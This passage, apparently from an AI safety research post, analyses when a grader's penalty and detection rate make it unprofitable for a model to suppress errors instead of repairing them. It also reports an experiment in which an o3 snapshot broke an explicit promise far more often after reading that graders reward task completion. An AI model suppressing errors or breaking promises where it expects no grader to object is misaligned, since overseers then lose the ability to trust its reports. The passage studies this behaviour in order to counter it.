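In the earlier example, s was 80% and r was 27.5%. With a penalty of 0.75, the grader must flag suppressing patches at least 70 percentage points more often than honest repairs. With a penalty of 0.5, even a perfect detector is not enough. Adding a single test that made a security check fail had a similar effect in that example without a detector, because it cut s to 20%.

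A model might also learn to avoid suppressing errors only where it predicts that a grader would object. Højmark and colleagues tested a similar possibility with a coding task that a model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. A late training snapshot of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time after reading documents claiming that graders reward finishing the task, and 9% of the time after reading documents claiming that they reward honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. The experiment did not involve hidden errors, but its results are a reason to count them in ordinary projects as well as in training tasks.
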